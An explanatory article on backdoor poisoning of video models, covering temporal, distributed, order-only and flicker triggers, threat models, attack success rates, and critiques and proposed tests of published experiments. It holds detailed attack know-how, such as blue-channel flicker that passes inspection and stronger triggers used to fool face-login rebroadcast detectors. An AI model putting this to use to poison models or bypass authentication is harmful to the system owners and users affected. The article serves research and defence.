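# Backdoor triggers spread across the frames of a video

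## Video models and backdoor poisoning

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model gives normal answers unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an output the attacker chose in advance. Early work on backdoors concerned image classifiers, where the trigger might be a sticker or a small checkerboard in one corner of a picture. In video, an attacker can also use a temporal trigger, which lies in how the frames change over time, such as a flicker, an altered order or a movement. Any single frame may then look ordinary.

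Most of the research concerns action recognition, in which a model assigns a short video one label from a fixed list, such as "archery" or "playing flute". *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the harm a wrong label could do with the example of a sign-language system that translates "help" as "fine".

The experiments often use two public data sets. UCF-101 holds 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 human actions, according to the *UCF101* page of CRCV, a computer-vision centre at the University of Central Florida. HMDB-51 holds about 7,000 videos of 51 actions from films and the web (Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page lists 6,849). Both are small by current standards, so researchers usually start with a model already trained on a larger collection, such as Kinetics-400 (roughly 240,000 training videos), and then continue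 training it on the smaller set.

### From video to clip

A video file typically holds 25 or 30 frames per second, and few models take all of them. A model usually receives a clip, a short set of frames, often 8 to 64. A clip is described by the number of frames it contains, $T$, and the stride $\tau$, the step between one sampled frame and the next, so it covers about $T \times \tau$ frames of the original. For example, *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) starts from 64 consecutive frames, about two seconds at 30 frames per second. A stride of 2 keeps 32 of these frames, and a stride of 16 keeps only 4.

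Video models vary widely in how many frames they take from a video and how far apart those frames are. *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) describes one model trained on 64 consecutive frames, or 2.56 seconds of video, and another that takes every fifth frame, covering five seconds with 25 frames. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) uses 8 frames spaced 32 apart, so each clip spans about 256 frames but skips nearly all of them.

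The model also receives only part of each picture. Training code usually shrinks the frames until the shorter side is about 256 pixels, cuts out a square of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, and sometimes mirrors it. The starting frame is random too. At test time, Feichtenhofer and colleagues instead take 10 clips at even intervals along the video and 3 crops from each, run the model on all 30 views and average the results. Because of this sampling and cropping, a trigger that occupies a single frame or one corner may never reach the model.

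### Four ways to combine frames

The simplest video model is an image model. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over the pixels of a picture, produces a list of class scores for each frame separately, and the program averages the lists:

$$s(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is frame $t$ and $g(x_t)$ is its list of scores. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so a shuffled clip gets the same scores as the original. Carreira and Zisserman point out that such a model cannot distinguish opening a door from closing one. Poisoning therefore cannot teach this network an order-only trigger, which rearranges the frames of a clip without changing their content.

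Inside the network, each frame becomes a stack of feature maps called channels. *TSM* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2018) introduced the Temporal Shift Module, which moves one eighth of each frame's channels to the next frame and another eighth to the previous frame. The ordinary image filters that follow then mix information from neighbouring frames without extra parameters, and each shift adds two frames to the range that can affect a given result. Compared with a network that averages frames, the shift raised accuracy from 91.7 to 95.9 percent on UCF-101 and from 30.4 to 61.7 percent on Something-Something V2, a data set of hand actions with objects in which the order of events often decides the label.

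The first of those gains deserves some suspicion, because a network that ignores frame order already gets 91.7 percent on UCF-101. A high score on that data set is therefore poor evidence that a model uses time at all, and most of the backdoor experiments use it. Determining whether a model has learned a temporal trigger requires testing it with the trigger itself and with versions that lack the temporal part.

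Recurrent models, the second family, also begin with an image network that turns every frame into a list of features. A recurrent layer, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM), then processes these lists in sequence and updates an internal state at each step, so the final state depends on the order of the frames. The layer receives only a summary of each frame, and Carreira and Zisserman warn that fine motion may be lost by then. Recurrent models can be much less accurate than the third family. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) measured 76.6 percent on UCF-101 for a recurrent model and 91.5 percent for a network of the third family. The image network in their recurrent model stayed fixed during training, so poisoned videos could change only the LSTM on top.

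Networks of the third family use 3D convolutions, whose filters cover a patch of the picture across several consecutive frames and so respond directly to change. Carreira and Zisserman's I3D obtains these filters by "inflating" those of an image network. An $N \times N$ filter becomes an $N \times N \times N$ filter, with the original weights copied $N$ times along the time axis and divided by $N$. On a video that repeats a single picture, the new filter gives the same response as the original filter gives on that picture. I3D therefore starts out averaging over time and becomes sensitive to change through training on videos.

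Two later designs, S3D and R(2+1)D, save computation by splitting each 3D filter into a spatial filter and a temporal one. SlowFast runs two 3D networks side by side. In the example above, the slow pathway gets the 4 frames at stride 16 and mainly captures which objects are present. The fast pathway gets the 32 frames at stride 2, has an eighth as many channels, and mainly captures motion. Connections feed the fast pathway's features into the slow one.

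The fourth family consists of transformers, the architecture behind large language models. TimeSformer, from Bertasius and colleagues, cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches in a frame of 224 by 224. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a learned code for the patch's position in the picture and in time. Attention then lets each patch draw on other patches, with weights that depend on how well they match. Attention across all the patches in an 8-frame clip takes 1,569 comparisons per patch. TimeSformer reduces this to 206 by having each patch draw first on the patches at the same place in the other frames, then on the rest of its own frame.

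Bertasius and colleagues also trained a version of their model without the temporal step. Its accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.9 percent on Kinetics-400, but from 59.5 to 36.6 percent on Something-Something V2. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks.

Transformers have since become more common. *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) attributes this partly to faster training, since a transformer can process frames in parallel while a recurrent network must process them in sequence. Backdoor research has been slower to adopt them. Zhao and colleagues attacked I3D and a recurrent model, and Li and colleagues tested SlowFast, R(2+1)D, S3D and I3D in their main experiments and TimeSformer in an appendix.

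### How poisoning works

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to train a model to sort videos into ten actions, and it has 1,000 training videos, 100 for each action.

1. The attacker picks a target class, the label that the trigger should produce. Here it is "waving". The attacker also picks a trigger: a small white square in the corner of every frame. Because each frame carries the same pattern, this is a repeated trigger, and one frame is enough to reveal it.
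2. The attacker takes 50 videos of the other nine actions, adds the square to each, and changes their labels to "waving".
3. The company trains its model in the usual way. Training rewards the model for reproducing the labels it is given. For 950 videos the action predicts the label. For the 50 altered ones only the square does, so the model learns both rules.
4. The company tests the model on 200 new videos, 20 for each action, and 180 come out right. An unpoisoned model would have scored about the same, so nothing looks wrong.
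5. The attacker adds the square to the 180 test videos that do not show waving. The model labels 171 of them "waving".

Three quantities summarise the result. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on videos without the trigger, here 180 of 200, or 90 percent. It means little without the figure for an unpoisoned model beside it, since the question is what the backdoor cost. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test videos from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, here 171 of 180, or 95 percent. In symbols, with $f$ for the model, $G$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $t$ for the target class and $y$ for a video's true label:

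$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\left|\{(x,y) : y \neq t,\ f(G(x)) = t\}\right|}{\left|\{(x,y) : y \neq t\}\right|}$$

The count of successful attacks excludes videos that really show the target action, because a correct answer on them would look like one. A careful experiment also runs the triggered videos through an unpoisoned model. If that model answers "waving" too, the pattern fools video models by itself, and the poisoning explains less of the attack's success.

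The poisoning rate is the share of training videos that the attacker altered, 50 of 1,000 or 5 percent in the example. Published rates are not always comparable, because authors divide by different totals. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30 percent of the target class, which on UCF-101 meant 30 of the 101 videos in that class and 0.3 percent of the whole data set. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Look, Listen, and Attack*, poisoned 10 percent of the whole set, a share more than thirty times as large.

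When Hammoud and colleagues put a patch into every frame of the poisoned videos, their I3D model had a clean accuracy of 93.95 percent on UCF-101, the same as the unpoisoned model, and an attack success rate of 99.63 percent.

The company in the example could have caught the attack by watching the 50 videos, since someone running under the label "waving" is an obvious mistake. Poisoned-label attacks have this weakness because the triggered training videos also carry a wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the square only to videos that really show waving, so every label is correct and a reviewer finds no mismatch. This attack is much harder, however, because the model can learn the label from the action and ignore the square.

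### Three kinds of attacker

How alarming an attack success rate (ASR) is depends on what the attacker had to control to achieve it. Researchers specify this in a threat model, and those studying video use three.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outsider who supplies training data. The attacker knows the list of classes but not which model the victim will train. They collect suitable videos, add the trigger and slip the videos into the training set under the wrong label. This assumption fits how video data sets are built (UCF-101 consists of YouTube uploads), though it requires the victim to accept the labels along with the videos. The experiments, however, let the attacker manipulate a random 20 percent of the training videos in every class, which is a lot for someone who only contributes files.

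Hammoud and colleagues assume that the victim lacks the computing power to train a model, so it gives the data and network design to a contractor. The victim accepts the finished model if it performs well on a private set of test videos. Since the victim only checks accuracy on clean videos, the contractor can poison as much of the training data as it likes. The contractor also knows how the system samples and crops its clips, and can fit the trigger to that procedure.

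Which of these two attackers is involved affects whether frame-by-frame inspection can help. The outsider's victim has the poisoned videos and can examine them before training, but the contractor's victim never receives them and can examine only the model or the videos that people later submit to it.

The third attacker, in the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, can read the full training set and knows the model's architecture, but does not control the victim's training and may add only a small number of altered videos. The attacker can therefore train a clean copy of the victim's model and use it to compute an effective trigger in advance. Li and colleagues call this access to the clean training set impractical, and for a company's private recordings they are probably right. The objection is weaker where the victim trains on a public data set, which anyone can download, although the attacker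 must still get the altered videos into the victim's copy.

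## When a trigger lies in the sequence and not in any frame

A victim who holds the poisoned videos can inspect them frame by frame, but this helps only if single frames contain evidence of the trigger. Triggers differ greatly in how much evidence they leave in single frames, and some leave none. To state the differences exactly, let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be a clean clip of $T$ frames and $x' = (x'_1, \dots, x'_T)$ the same clip with the trigger.

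### Four ways to alter a clip

With a repeated trigger, the attacker applies the same change $P$ to every frame:

$$x'_t = P(x_t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The white square in the company example is such a change. Researchers still apply image triggers to video frames as baselines. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025), for example, uses four of them.

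A distributed trigger also changes the frames, but each change is too faint to give its frame away:

$$x'_t = x_t + \delta_t$$

The changes $\delta_t$ can vary over time. For example, in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (2022), the average colour of the frames follows a sine wave, so a single frame has only a slight tint. The Fourier trigger of Li and colleagues is also of this kind. A trigger can fit the formula without being distributed, since a large $\delta_t$ would be obvious in every frame. The evidence for a distributed trigger must be weak in each frame and strong over the clip, so whether a trigger is distributed is a matter of degree.

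An order-only trigger leaves every pixel alone and rearranges the frames:

$$x'_t = x_{\pi(t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a permutation, a list that names each position from 1 to $T$ exactly once.

Between the distributed and the order-only trigger lies a case in which every frame is authentic but the attacker repeats some frames and drops others, as happens when a video stalls or plays too fast. Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, give one rule for this case and for reordering:

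$$x'_t = x_{\sigma(t)}$$

The map $\sigma$ may send any position to any other. If it uses each position exactly once, the trigger is order-only. Otherwise, at least one frame is repeated and at least one is missing, so the clip is retimed. The Jitter trigger swaps pairs of frames, so it is order-only. The Latency trigger repeats the first frame and drops the last ones, while the Rate trigger skips frames to speed the recording up or repeats them to slow it down.

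### What a frame-by-frame check cannot find

An order-only trigger rearranges a clip's frames without adding, removing or changing any. Suppose a person or program gives each frame a suspicion score $h(x_t)$ and combines the scores without regard to position, for example by taking the highest. The triggered clip has the same scores as the clean one, in a different order, so it gets the same verdict. This is true for any $h$, so a better scoring function does not help.

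Frame order also has no effect on the output of the model that averages the class scores of single frames. If the attacker in the company example reordered the frames of 50 videos and labelled them "waving", the effect on such a model would be the same as adding 50 ordinary videos with wrong labels. Training on them might lower its accuracy, but reordering the frames of a test clip would never change the label it predicts.

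The argument assumes that the inspector does not know where each frame belongs. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, tested a trigger called Shift, which leaves the frames themselves unchanged but starts the recording partway through and wraps round to the beginning. When they compared clean and triggered recordings position by position, the average similarity was only 0.20, where 1 means identical. A defender with the original recording would notice the change at once, but one with only the triggered version has nothing to compare it with.

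The trigger must be present in the clip the model receives, which may differ from the file. If the attacker swaps neighbouring frames throughout a video, so that it runs 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, a clip sampled with stride 2 contains either frames 2, 4, 6 or frames 1, 3, 5. Both clips are in normal order, so the trigger is gone.

Models that combine frames over time can in principle learn order-only triggers, and two experiments from 2026 show that some do and some do not. Both tested attacks on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange short pulses and keep a decaying trace of earlier input, so their response depends on when the input arrives. The experiments used recordings from event cameras, which detect changes in brightness at each pixel, instead of ordinary video. Software groups these changes into frames, 10 or 16 per recording.

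Jitter swaps pairs of frames. With ten frames and a single swap, only the first and sixth frames change places. Miah and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the whole training set and gave the altered recordings the wrong label. Jitter's attack success rate (ASR) was near 100 percent on all three of their data sets, whether it swapped one pair of frames or five.

Shift did far worse, with an ASR of 0 to 22 percent across the six combinations of data set and network that Riaño and colleagues tried. They say it failed because rolling a recording hardly disturbs the timing between neighbouring events. Their attack was also clean-label, which is harder in general, but that alone does not explain the result, since two of their other triggers reached 100 percent in several cases under the same conditions. Those triggers move events between frames, so the frames change and only the total over time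 stays the same. No experiment has compared a swap and a roll with the labels, data and network held fixed.

Retimed clips come close to the order-only case without satisfying the equality. If frame $i$ has the class scores $g(x_i)$ and appears $n_i$ times, the averaging model computes

$$s(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} n_i\, g(x_i)$$

Delaying a video by two frames makes the first frame appear three times and drops the last two. This changes an averaging model's scores, but the change depends on what the video shows, much as it would if the clip had started slightly earlier. The model therefore has little consistent evidence to learn from. A person who looks at the frames one at a time finds nothing wrong, although comparing them would reveal exact duplicates.

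Hammoud and colleagues note that their retimed trigger, frame lag, works even on TSM, a network built from image filters, where it had an attack success rate of 97.96 percent on UCF-101. This is consistent with the formula because TSM's shifts mix neighbouring frames before any averaging.

### How weak evidence adds up

A distributed trigger also escapes frame-by-frame inspection because it may shift each frame's score only slightly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector gives clean frames an average score of 0 and triggered frames an average of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold that falsely flags 5 percent of clean frames would catch only about 9 percent of triggered frames.

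Now average the scores of 32 frames. The triggered mean stays at 0.3, but if the frames are independent, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. The separation becomes

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 1.7 \text{ standard deviations}$$

With the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, the inspector now catches about half of the triggered clips. This calculation doesn't use the order of the frames, so a model that averages over frames could learn such a trigger, and a defender could find it by adding up weak scores over the clip. Neither is possible when the trigger lies only in the order of the frames, however long the clip is.

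Assuming independence is optimistic, because the frames of a clip share a scene, a light source and a camera. If the scores of any two frames have a correlation of 0.5, the average score of 32 frames has a standard deviation of about 0.72, and the separation falls from 1.7 to about 0.4. Longer clips hardly help, because averaging does not remove the noise that all frames share.

Order can remove the shared part. Suppose the trigger raises the score by 0.3 in odd frames and lowers it by 0.3 in even ones. The plain average is now the same with and without the trigger. A model that subtracts the even frames from the odd ones cancels whatever they have in common, including the shared noise. With the same correlation of 0.5, the separation is

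$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.5/32}} = 2.4 \text{ standard deviations}$$

An averaging model could at most detect that the scores vary slightly more than usual. Both triggers in this example are equally faint in any one frame, but only the alternating one needs a model that uses time. A distributed trigger is therefore not necessarily temporal in the strict sense.

### Two tests that separate the cases

Two simple tests could settle whether a trigger lies in the sequence and not in any frame. In the first, an experimenter tests single frames, either by training an image classifier to tell triggered frames from clean ones or by giving the backdoored model a clip made of copies of one triggered frame. A clip of copies of a clean frame serves as the control, since a frozen clip is an odd input for a video model and may produce odd labels without any trigger.

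The second test randomly shuffles the frames of triggered clips and measures the ASR again. It also needs shuffled clean clips from other classes as a control. If the backdoored model assigns those clips to the target class, disorder in general sets off the backdoor, and the attacker's particular order does not matter.

| Trigger | One frame by itself | After shuffling | Model that averages frame scores |
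|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Carries the whole trigger | Still works | Can learn it |
| Distributed, evidence adds up | Little better than chance | Still works | Can learn it |
| Distributed, evidence depends on sequence | Little better than chance | Fails | Learns little or nothing |
| Retimed | Authentic frame | Should fail, unless duplicates suffice | Learns little |
| Order-only | Authentic frame | Fails, unless any disorder works | Cannot learn it |

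Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Hammoud and colleagues report neither test on their backdoored models, and no later study of video backdoors seems to have run them in full. This matters most for Li and colleagues, who write that "only a combination of subtle patterns in consecutive frames" can set off their backdoor. The design of their trigger makes that plausible, but a trigger whose faint traces simply add up across frames would also be hard to see in one frame, and it would work just as well with the frames shuffled.

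Several experiments come close to one of the tests. In their supplement, Hammoud and colleagues altered only 1, 8 or 16 of the 32 frames, using the same number in training and at test time. On UCF-101, a patch in a single frame gave an ASR of 92.62 percent. This suggests that one frame holds nearly all the evidence needed to trigger the backdoor. The experiment falls short of a single-frame test because the model still received the other 31 frames, and a 3D network can detect the patch's brief appearance as a change between frames.

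FTrojan, a much fainter trigger that slightly alters certain spatial frequencies of a picture, behaved differently in the same experiment. With the identical change in 1 frame, its ASR was 3.52 percent, with 8 frames 3.75 percent, and with 16 frames 95.00 percent. By its formula FTrojan is a repeated trigger, yet a few frames were not enough. The model may have needed to accumulate weak evidence across more frames. Or it may never have learned the backdoor from so few altered frames, since the training videos had the same number of altered frames as the test videos.

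*Flashy Backdoor* (2024), another attack on spiking networks, varied the length of the trigger from 1 to 8 frames and found that larger triggers needed fewer frames. Triggers also worked less well the later they came in the recording. A model that averages its frames would weight them all equally, so these networks must treat early and late frames differently. *BadDreamer* (2026), on models that predict driving scenes, compares a trigger in all four input frames with one in only the last two. The two conditions differ in both the number of triggered frames and their timing, so the comparison cannot separate accumulation from sequence either.

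The work closest to the shuffling test is *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Unlike backdoors, adversarial attacks alter the input of a trained model without poisoning its training data. The paper finds that action-recognition models are robust to changes in frame order, and uses shuffling as a defence for that reason. If clean clips also keep their labels after shuffling in a backdoor experiment, a fall in the ASR would suggest that the backdoor depends on frame order, not that shuffling confuses the model in general. The paper's procedure would need a small change, because it fills each position with a short run of frames copied from a random place nearby. This can duplicate some frames and drop others, which changes the clip's timing as well as its order.

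### Patterns that change from frame to frame

A trigger can change from frame to frame and still lie in the individual frames. In their main comparison, Hammoud and colleagues applied each of five image triggers both statically, with the same pattern in every frame, and dynamically, with a different pattern in each frame. They trained I3D on 32-frame clips, poisoned 10 percent of the whole training set, and altered every frame of the poisoned clips. Their datasets were UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, a subset of Kinetics-400 with actions that can be recognised by sound.

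The dynamic patch moves to a new place in each frame. The blended picture gives way to random noise that differs per frame. The sine pattern changes its frequency, the warping trigger bends each frame differently, and FTrojan alters a different frequency component each time. The ASR in percent, static first and dynamic second, was:

| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
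| Patch | 99.63 → 99.97 | 98.89 → 99.54 | 99.09 → 99.74 |
| Blended picture or noise | 99.26 → 99.44 | 86.73 → 95.95 | 97.54 → 95.79 |
| Sine pattern | 99.97 → 100.00 | 99.80 → 100.00 | 99.87 → 100.00 |
| Warping | 99.84 → 99.79 | 99.61 → 99.80 | 99.09 → 99.61 |
| FTrojan | 99.34 → 99.34 | 97.52 → 98.69 | 97.86 → 95.27 |

All but one of the 30 figures exceed 95 percent, so both versions clearly work when the attacker may change labels and poison a tenth of the data. The results of Hammoud and colleagues do not support their further claim that the dynamic version "almost always" improves both clean accuracy and ASR. ASR rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in three. Clean accuracy rose in only five, stayed the same in two and fell in eight. Both improved together in just four.

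Most of the differences are also tiny, often a few tenths of a point between scores near the maximum, and the tables do not show how much results vary between repeated training runs. The one large gain, for the blended trigger on HMDB-51, can't be attributed to variation over time alone, because the dynamic version also replaces a picture with noise.

Tests in the supplement help show how much of the difference between static and dynamic triggers comes from change over time. When the attacker alters only one frame, the pattern cannot vary within the clip, so the static and dynamic versions should perform alike unless the patterns themselves differ in strength. With one altered frame on Kinetics-Sounds, the blended trigger had an ASR of 49.09 percent in its static version and 4.66 percent in its dynamic one, while the sine trigger had 88.93 and 69.17 percent. The dynamic versions are evidently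 different image triggers, and some of them are weaker on this data set.

Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2020 under clean labels, adding a small patch to 30 percent of the target class. The ASR was between 0 and 1.4 percent with a fixed patch, and between 0 and 4.1 percent with a patch that had a new random pattern in each frame. Varying the patch over time did not make the attack effective, because the model could learn the correctly labelled videos without relying on the trigger.

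Changing a trigger's position from frame to frame does not hide it. A white square that jumps around the picture is visible in every frame, so an inspector who stops the video anywhere will find it. A per-frame check depends only on how visible a pattern is within a frame, which is separate from how much the pattern changes between frames. The jumping doesn't make the order of the frames informative either, because if the square lands at a random place in each frame, shuffling the clip produces another clip with a jumping square.

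## Flicker: periodic changes of brightness or colour

An inspector can spot a white square in any frame because it covers only some of the pixels. An attacker can avoid leaving such a pattern by making the whole picture flicker, changing its brightness or colour by a small amount that rises and falls from frame to frame. The two main examples date from 2019 and 2022, and both target face login, not action recognition.

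### The check before face recognition

A face-login system has to establish whose face the camera sees and whether that person is really there. Face recognition establishes only whose face it is, so if someone holds up a phone playing a video of the account's owner, it correctly identifies the owner. Systems that run without a human guard therefore first use a rebroadcast detector, a model that labels each video "alive" or "rebroadcast", and pass only the "alive" videos on to face recognition. Blinking, head movement and changes of expression help distinguish the two, which is one reason to give the detector a video instead of a single picture.

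The attacker's target class is "alive", so the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered rebroadcast videos that the detector labels alive.

That figure is harder to interpret because the rebroadcast detector has only two classes. Any error it makes on a replayed video produces the label the attacker wants, so any distortion that causes such errors looks like a successful backdoor. In a model with 101 actions, a distortion that merely causes errors will send few videos to the attacker's chosen label. The comparison with an unpoisoned model therefore matters even more here.

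### A wave of brightness

Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, multiply every pixel of frame $j$ by the same factor:

$$x'_j = x_j\left[(1-\Delta) + \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi\omega j}{F}\right)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the number of frames per second, $\omega$ is the number of flicker cycles per second (Hz) and $\Delta$ is the strength. The factor moves between $1-2\Delta$ and 1, so the trigger only darkens the picture. At $\Delta = 0.05$ the darkest frames lose 10 percent of their brightness. The idea came from video watermarking, where engineers had already hidden marks in films by varying the average brightness of the frames.

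A person replaying a video on a hand-held phone can't control the angle, the distance or how the system crops the face. A small patch in one corner might end up outside the crop. With a uniform factor the geometry makes no difference. If $R$ is any rotation, crop or change of size, and $a_j$ is the factor for frame $j$, then

$$R(a_j x_j) = a_j R(x_j)$$

The transformed frame is darker by exactly the same proportion. Bhalerao and colleagues tested this in software with rotations of up to 15 degrees, scale changes of up to 20 percent and slight shears, and the ASR did not fall.

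Their small detector received 12 frames at stride 2 from video at 24 frames per second, so each input covered about one second. Each frame was a face crop of 64 by 64 pixels. Two layers of 3D filters processed the frames in overlapping groups of three, and an LSTM with six units combined the groups. The videos came from Replay-Attack, a public collection of 1,300 short clips of 50 people, including replays on an iPhone and an iPad as well as printed photographs. Without poisoning, the detector misclassified 1.2 percent of the real clips and 3.5 percent of the spoofed ones.

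In the poisoned-label version, the attacker adds the flicker to some rebroadcast videos and relabels them as alive. Bhalerao and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the rebroadcast class, though they also loosely describe it as a share of the training data. They found that a rate of 3 percent was enough at a frequency of 1 Hz. At a rate of 10 percent, even a training strength of 0.025 could work, and raising it much above 0.10 brought little further gain.

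Frequency had a large effect. With a poisoning rate of 20 percent and a strength of 0.2, the ASR reached 100 percent from 4 Hz to 6 Hz, the fastest flicker that 12 samples per second can represent. Bhalerao and colleagues do not explain why faster flicker works better, but the network's design may be the reason. Three sampled frames cover a quarter of a second, or one full cycle at 4 Hz, so the 3D filters can respond to the whole cycle directly. At 1 Hz, three frames show only a gradual change, and the tiny LSTM has to combine several groups of frames to detect the cycle.

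However, the 100 percent figure comes from a strong trigger, which at a strength of 0.2 dims the darkest frames to 60 percent of their original brightness. Bhalerao and colleagues also found that strong flicker made an unpoisoned detector pass some replayed videos, so at high strengths part of the ASR comes from distortion alone. They don't report the backdoored detectors' accuracy on ordinary videos, so it is unclear whether the backdoor reduced it.

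The clean-label version, which adds the flicker to genuine live videos, was much less effective. The ASR rose above that of an unpoisoned detector only once the poisoning rate reached 20 percent of the live class. With half of the live videos poisoned at a strength of 0.05, and a strength of 0.15 at test, the ASR was a little over 50 percent. Poisoning more videos consistently raised the ASR, but faster or stronger flicker no longer did. An ASR of 50 percent could still be enough against a login that allows repeated attempts, but few attackers will be able to alter half of a company's live recordings.

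### A little less blue in every second frame

Three years later, Guo, Tondi and Barni moved the flicker from overall brightness to the blue channel in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*. (Tondi and Barni also worked on the 2019 trigger.) In the scenario this paper assumes, a company pays a third party to collect its training videos, then removes any that are wrongly labelled. The attacker therefore has to leave the labels unchanged, and the poisoned videos have to pass inspection.

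Every pixel consists of a red, a green and a blue value. The attacker leaves red and green as they are and multiplies the blue values of frame $j$ by

$$(1-\Delta) + \Delta\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(j-1)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of a cycle in frames. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $T = 2$, the cosine alternates between 1 and −1. The factor is $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$ in odd frames and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in even ones. For a hypothetical skin-coloured pixel, the values are:

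| Frame | Cosine | Factor on blue | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 200, 150, 120 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 200, 150, 96 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 200, 150, 120 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.8 | 200, 150, 96 |

Half of the frames are identical to the originals, and the rest are slightly yellow because blue has been removed from them. The change has no edge, texture or location, and a warmer lamp or a different white-balance setting would alter every pixel in much the same way. To call frame 2 suspicious, an inspector would have to know how blue it should have been. The brightness trigger is similarly hard to spot, because multiplying all three channels by 0.8 makes a frame look as if it had a slightly shorter exposure. A rule that flagged every frame this dark or this yellow would also flag many unaltered recordings made in poor light.

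Guo, Tondi and Barni chose blue because, in normal light, the human eye is least sensitive to it and most sensitive to yellowish green. The usual formula for converting colour video to grey weights blue at only about 11 percent. Multiplying only the blue channel by 0.8 therefore lowers the grey value of a neutral pixel by about 2 percent, whereas multiplying all three channels by 0.8 lowers it by 20 percent. A neural network has no built-in insensitivity to blue. It receives blue as one of three numbers per pixel and can learn to weight it as heavily as the others.

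The fastest flicker a video can carry repeats every two frames, which is 12.5 Hz at 25 frames per second. The recurrent detector in their main experiments took 50 consecutive frames, so a triggered clip contained 25 complete cycles. A model that sampled every second frame would receive only one of the two factors and therefore no flicker.

Part of this signal does not depend on time. The factor never rises above 1, so its average over a full cycle is $1-\Delta$, and a clip triggered at $\Delta = 0.1$ is on average 10 percent less blue than the original. A model that only averaged its frames could use this difference, but it would be weak evidence, because lamps and cameras also change the amount of blue from video to video. The alternation is stronger evidence for a model that compares neighbouring frames, as in the earlier calculation with odd and even frames.

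Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 experiments include the obvious control, a clip with a steady factor of $1-\Delta$ in every frame. If that clip also set off the backdoor, the backdoor would not need the flicker. Flicker at 1 Hz and at 4 Hz darkens a one-second clip by the same average amount, but the 4 Hz flicker worked better in the 2019 experiments, which is some indirect evidence that the detector did use changes over time.

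### Weak in training, strong at test

The owner of the training set may look through the videos before using them, but probably nobody is watching an unattended login. An attacker can therefore use a faint flicker in the poisoned training videos and a stronger one for the replay at login.

In 2019, Bhalerao and colleagues tested triggers at or above the strength used in training. Guo, Tondi and Barni trained at a strength of 0.07 and tested at 0.07, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which reduce blue in every second frame to 86, 80, 60 and 40 percent of its original value, respectively. The cycle length has to stay the same because the detector has learned that rhythm, but a larger change in blue at the same rhythm strengthens the signal that the detector treats as a sign of a live person. In one setting, where the attacker had chosen the live videos that were hardest to classify, raising the test strength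 from 0.07 to 0.3 increased the attack success rate from 52 to 79 percent.

Here too, a strong trigger might fool the detector by distortion alone. Guo, Tondi and Barni do not report the ASR of an unpoisoned detector, but one of their failed attacks is a fair substitute. When they poisoned a random 10 percent of the live videos, the ASR was only 5.4 percent at a strength of 0.3. That detector had hardly learned the backdoor, so the yellow flicker by itself evidently fooled it only rarely.

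The mismatch also matters for a defender who checks frames one at a time. The trigger is harder to spot in the training videos, where blue never falls below 86 percent. A login recording triggered at 0.3 loses 60 percent of its blue in every second frame, and those frames may look plainly wrong. An inspection of the training data could therefore miss the backdoor, but a review of failed or disputed logins could reveal it if the company keeps the recordings.

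For the attack to work, the replay must pass the rebroadcast detector, and the next model must still recognise the face despite the colour change. Guo, Tondi and Barni trained a face-recognition model on 50 people and tested it on 11,250 face images. It identified the person correctly in every image, both without the trigger and with it at each of the four strengths.

This result favours the attacker, but the test was easy. The training and test images were frames from the same videos, two for each person, so a test image could be nearly a copy of a training image. The triggered images also came from recordings of live people, while an actual attack would show the camera a replayed face. The result shows that losing blue in alternate frames does not by itself disrupt a recognition model trained on frames from the same recording. It is unknown how much margin remains with new recordings and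 a real screen.

### Invisible when paused, visible when playing

A trigger can be invisible in every paused frame but visible when the video plays. When the video is paused, the viewer has no neighbouring frame for comparison. During playback, the viewer sees the normal and yellowish versions in quick succession, and a colour difference that is unnoticeable in a single frame can appear as a shimmer.

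Guo, Tondi and Barni judged that people could hardly notice the blue flicker below a strength of 0.1 and could not perceive it at 0.07. They compared cycles of 2 and 8 frames and found the shorter one less visible, but noted that this difference appears only when the video is playing. Two clips with equally yellow frames can differ in how obvious the flicker is, so still frames are not enough to judge whether a flicker trigger is hidden.

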